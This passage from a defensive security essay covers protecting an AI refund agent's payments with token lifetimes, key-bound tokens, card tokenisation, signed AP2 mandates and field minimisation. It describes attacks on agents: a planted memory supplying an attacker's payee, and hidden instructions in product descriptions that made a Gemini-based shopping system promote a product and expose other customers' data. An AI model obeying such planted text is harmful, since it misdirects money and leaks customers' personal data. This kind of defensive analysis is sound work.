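A short token lifetime helps a great deal if one request goes to the wrong address, but it does almost nothing while the false address remains, because the agent keeps sending new tokens. At 30 refunds an hour, the attacker gets a request every two minutes on average, so even with five-minute tokens the attacker would nearly always have a working one. In that week, the attacker could copy the whole database whichever lifetime the retailer had chosen. The lifetime matters most when something else, such as an alert from a proxy,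 ends the redirection quickly.

One hour is a realistic lifetime for an access token, since the sample tokens in Campbell and colleagues' standard on resource indicators last 3,600 seconds. MCP recommends short lifetimes but doesn't specify a length. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that an agent's task may span several systems and run for an extended period. The client therefore keeps a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to sign in repeatedly. Refresh tokens are more valuable to a thief than access tokens because they represent all the access the user has granted. The harness sends them only to the authorisation server, so a false address for that server exposes them, but a false address for the processor doesn't.

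One common defence is to replace the refresh token at each use. If a thief and the client use the same refresh token, the server detects the reuse and cancels access. An attacker who relays every exchange can avoid this reuse by passing each new refresh token to the client and waiting for the client to send it back. Tying refresh tokens to a key prevents this.

A token's permissions determine how much a thief can do in the time available. Anthropic's automation token for unattended jobs is one example of a narrower credential. Campbell and colleagues explain that a broad request is riskier than it looks because a token that covers several permissions and several servers grants every permission at every server. If the refund agent requests one token to "issue refunds" and "read records" at both the processor and the database, it also gets permission to read records at the processor, which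 it may never need. Two separate tokens avoid this. If its processor offers them, the retailer could go further and use a token for a single refund, with the order and amount fixed when the authorisation server issues it. A thief could at most use that token to issue a refund the customer was already owed. NVIDIA advises revoking a token as soon as the task is complete, which would prevent a thief from using it after the real refund had gone through.

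### Substitute card numbers and encrypted fields

Card data needs separate protection, because a stolen card number works without any of the retailer's credentials. In card tokenisation, the customer types the number into a form that the processor controls. The processor stores the number and gives the retailer a substitute value, which the retailer uses for later charges and refunds. Only the processor, or in some versions the card network, can turn the substitute back into a card number.

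A substitute card number normally works only through the retailer's own account at the processor, so an attacker who receives one in a redirected request can't spend with it at another shop. However, the same request may carry the retailer's authentication token. If that is a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use, the attacker could charge the customer again, though the money would go to the retailer's account first. Substitute card numbers are therefore much safer when the authentication token is tied to a key.

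If the retailer has to pass on the card number itself, the customer's browser or the card terminal can encrypt that field with the processor's public key. Only the processor has the private key needed to decrypt it, so an attacker who receives the request at a false address can read the rest of the request but not the card number. The attacker might still try to submit the still-encrypted field in another payment, so the field should also contain the merchant, the order and the time, and the processor should check all of them.

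Neither method helps when a customer pastes a card number into the chat, because the conversation goes to the AI provider in readable form. Card numbers contain a check digit, so ordinary code can recognise them fairly easily. The harness can remove them before it calls the model or saves anything to memory.

### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Tokenisation and encryption hide the card number but don't control who receives the money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user sign what the agent may buy and whom it may pay. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) describes three signed documents, called mandates. The intent mandate records what the user wants, the cart mandate lists the items, price and shipping, and the payment mandate authorises payment to the merchant. The merchant's side verifies the signatures before taking the money.

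If a redirected request delivers a payment mandate to an attacker, the attacker can't change the payee or amount without invalidating the signature, but might present the same mandate again somewhere else. Debi and colleagues list this kind of replay among the threats they have not tested. A mandate that works only once and expires soon would limit replay.

The signature protects only against changes made after signing. In the ElizaOS experiments, a planted memory supplied the attacker's address before the agent made the transfer. If a planted memory did the same before a user signed a mandate, the mandate would name the attacker and its signature would still be valid.

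Debi and colleagues tested a different form of this weakness. They built a shopping system of four agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes in 30 trials. In ten ordinary trials, it returned sensible products. In ten others, a merchant's product description contained hidden instructions, and the system put that product first every time, although six of those results clearly contradicted the user's request. In the last ten, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' stored data. The system exposed another person's data in two trials and partly attempted to in three more. In one failure, it accepted an identity the user had simply claimed.

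The attacks didn't break any signatures, and the researchers didn't alter a stored address. They measured the product's rank, so the results don't show how many users would have approved the cart and paid. The figures are rough because the study used one shopping request, one model and ten trials per condition. Two exposures in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But the study supports the narrower claim that a valid signature is no evidence that the agent chose well.

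This matters more for the refund agent, because no customer is present to sign anything. The retailer would need its own equivalent of a mandate for refunds. A payment system separate from the agent could copy the payee from the original purchase and sign it. A false address in the agent's memory would then not affect the payee.

### Sending fewer fields

A key-bound token does not protect the customer's name in the same request. The most reliable defence for ordinary fields like this is to leave them out.

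The processor already knows who paid, so a refund request should need only the amount and the processor's reference for the payment. In the earlier example, three weeks of redirected refunds exposed 15,120 records. With the shorter request, the attacker would have 15,120 amounts and references, and would need a working processor token to look up the customers. The requests would also no longer contain details, such as a broken lamp, that the attacker could mention in messages to customers.

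Requests to the AI provider are harder to shorten, because the model needs to understand the complaint. The harness can replace the customer's name, email address and order number with placeholders, keep the real values in its own memory, and put them back when the model calls a tool. It can also send only the relevant order, not the customer's full history. Placeholders work well for values taken from a database but less well for free text, where a customer may mention an illness or give the address of the neighbour the lamp was a present for. Software that looks for personal details will miss some of these, and if it removes too much, the model may misjudge the refund.

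### Checking where the keys came from

Field encryption works only if the harness or payment form has the processor's real public key, and that key is itself a stored setting. Some programs download the key from the service's own server. If the retailer's payment form downloaded it through the altered base URL, the attacker's server would supply its own key and could then read the card number, so changing one address would defeat both the connection's encryption and the field's.

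Mandates have the same weakness. Whoever verifies a mandate needs a list of genuine signers' public keys, and an attacker who adds a key to that list can sign mandates that pass. MCP's specification contains a similar warning that checking whether a login response came from the expected authorisation server gives no protection if the client learned which server to expect from an unvalidated source.

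The retailer should therefore store these keys apart from the agent's address setting. It can add the processor's public key to the signed record that already holds the processor's address, and have the harness refuse any other key. Processors sometimes replace their keys, so an email announcing a new one may be genuine, but the retailer should confirm it by phone, as it would a new address.
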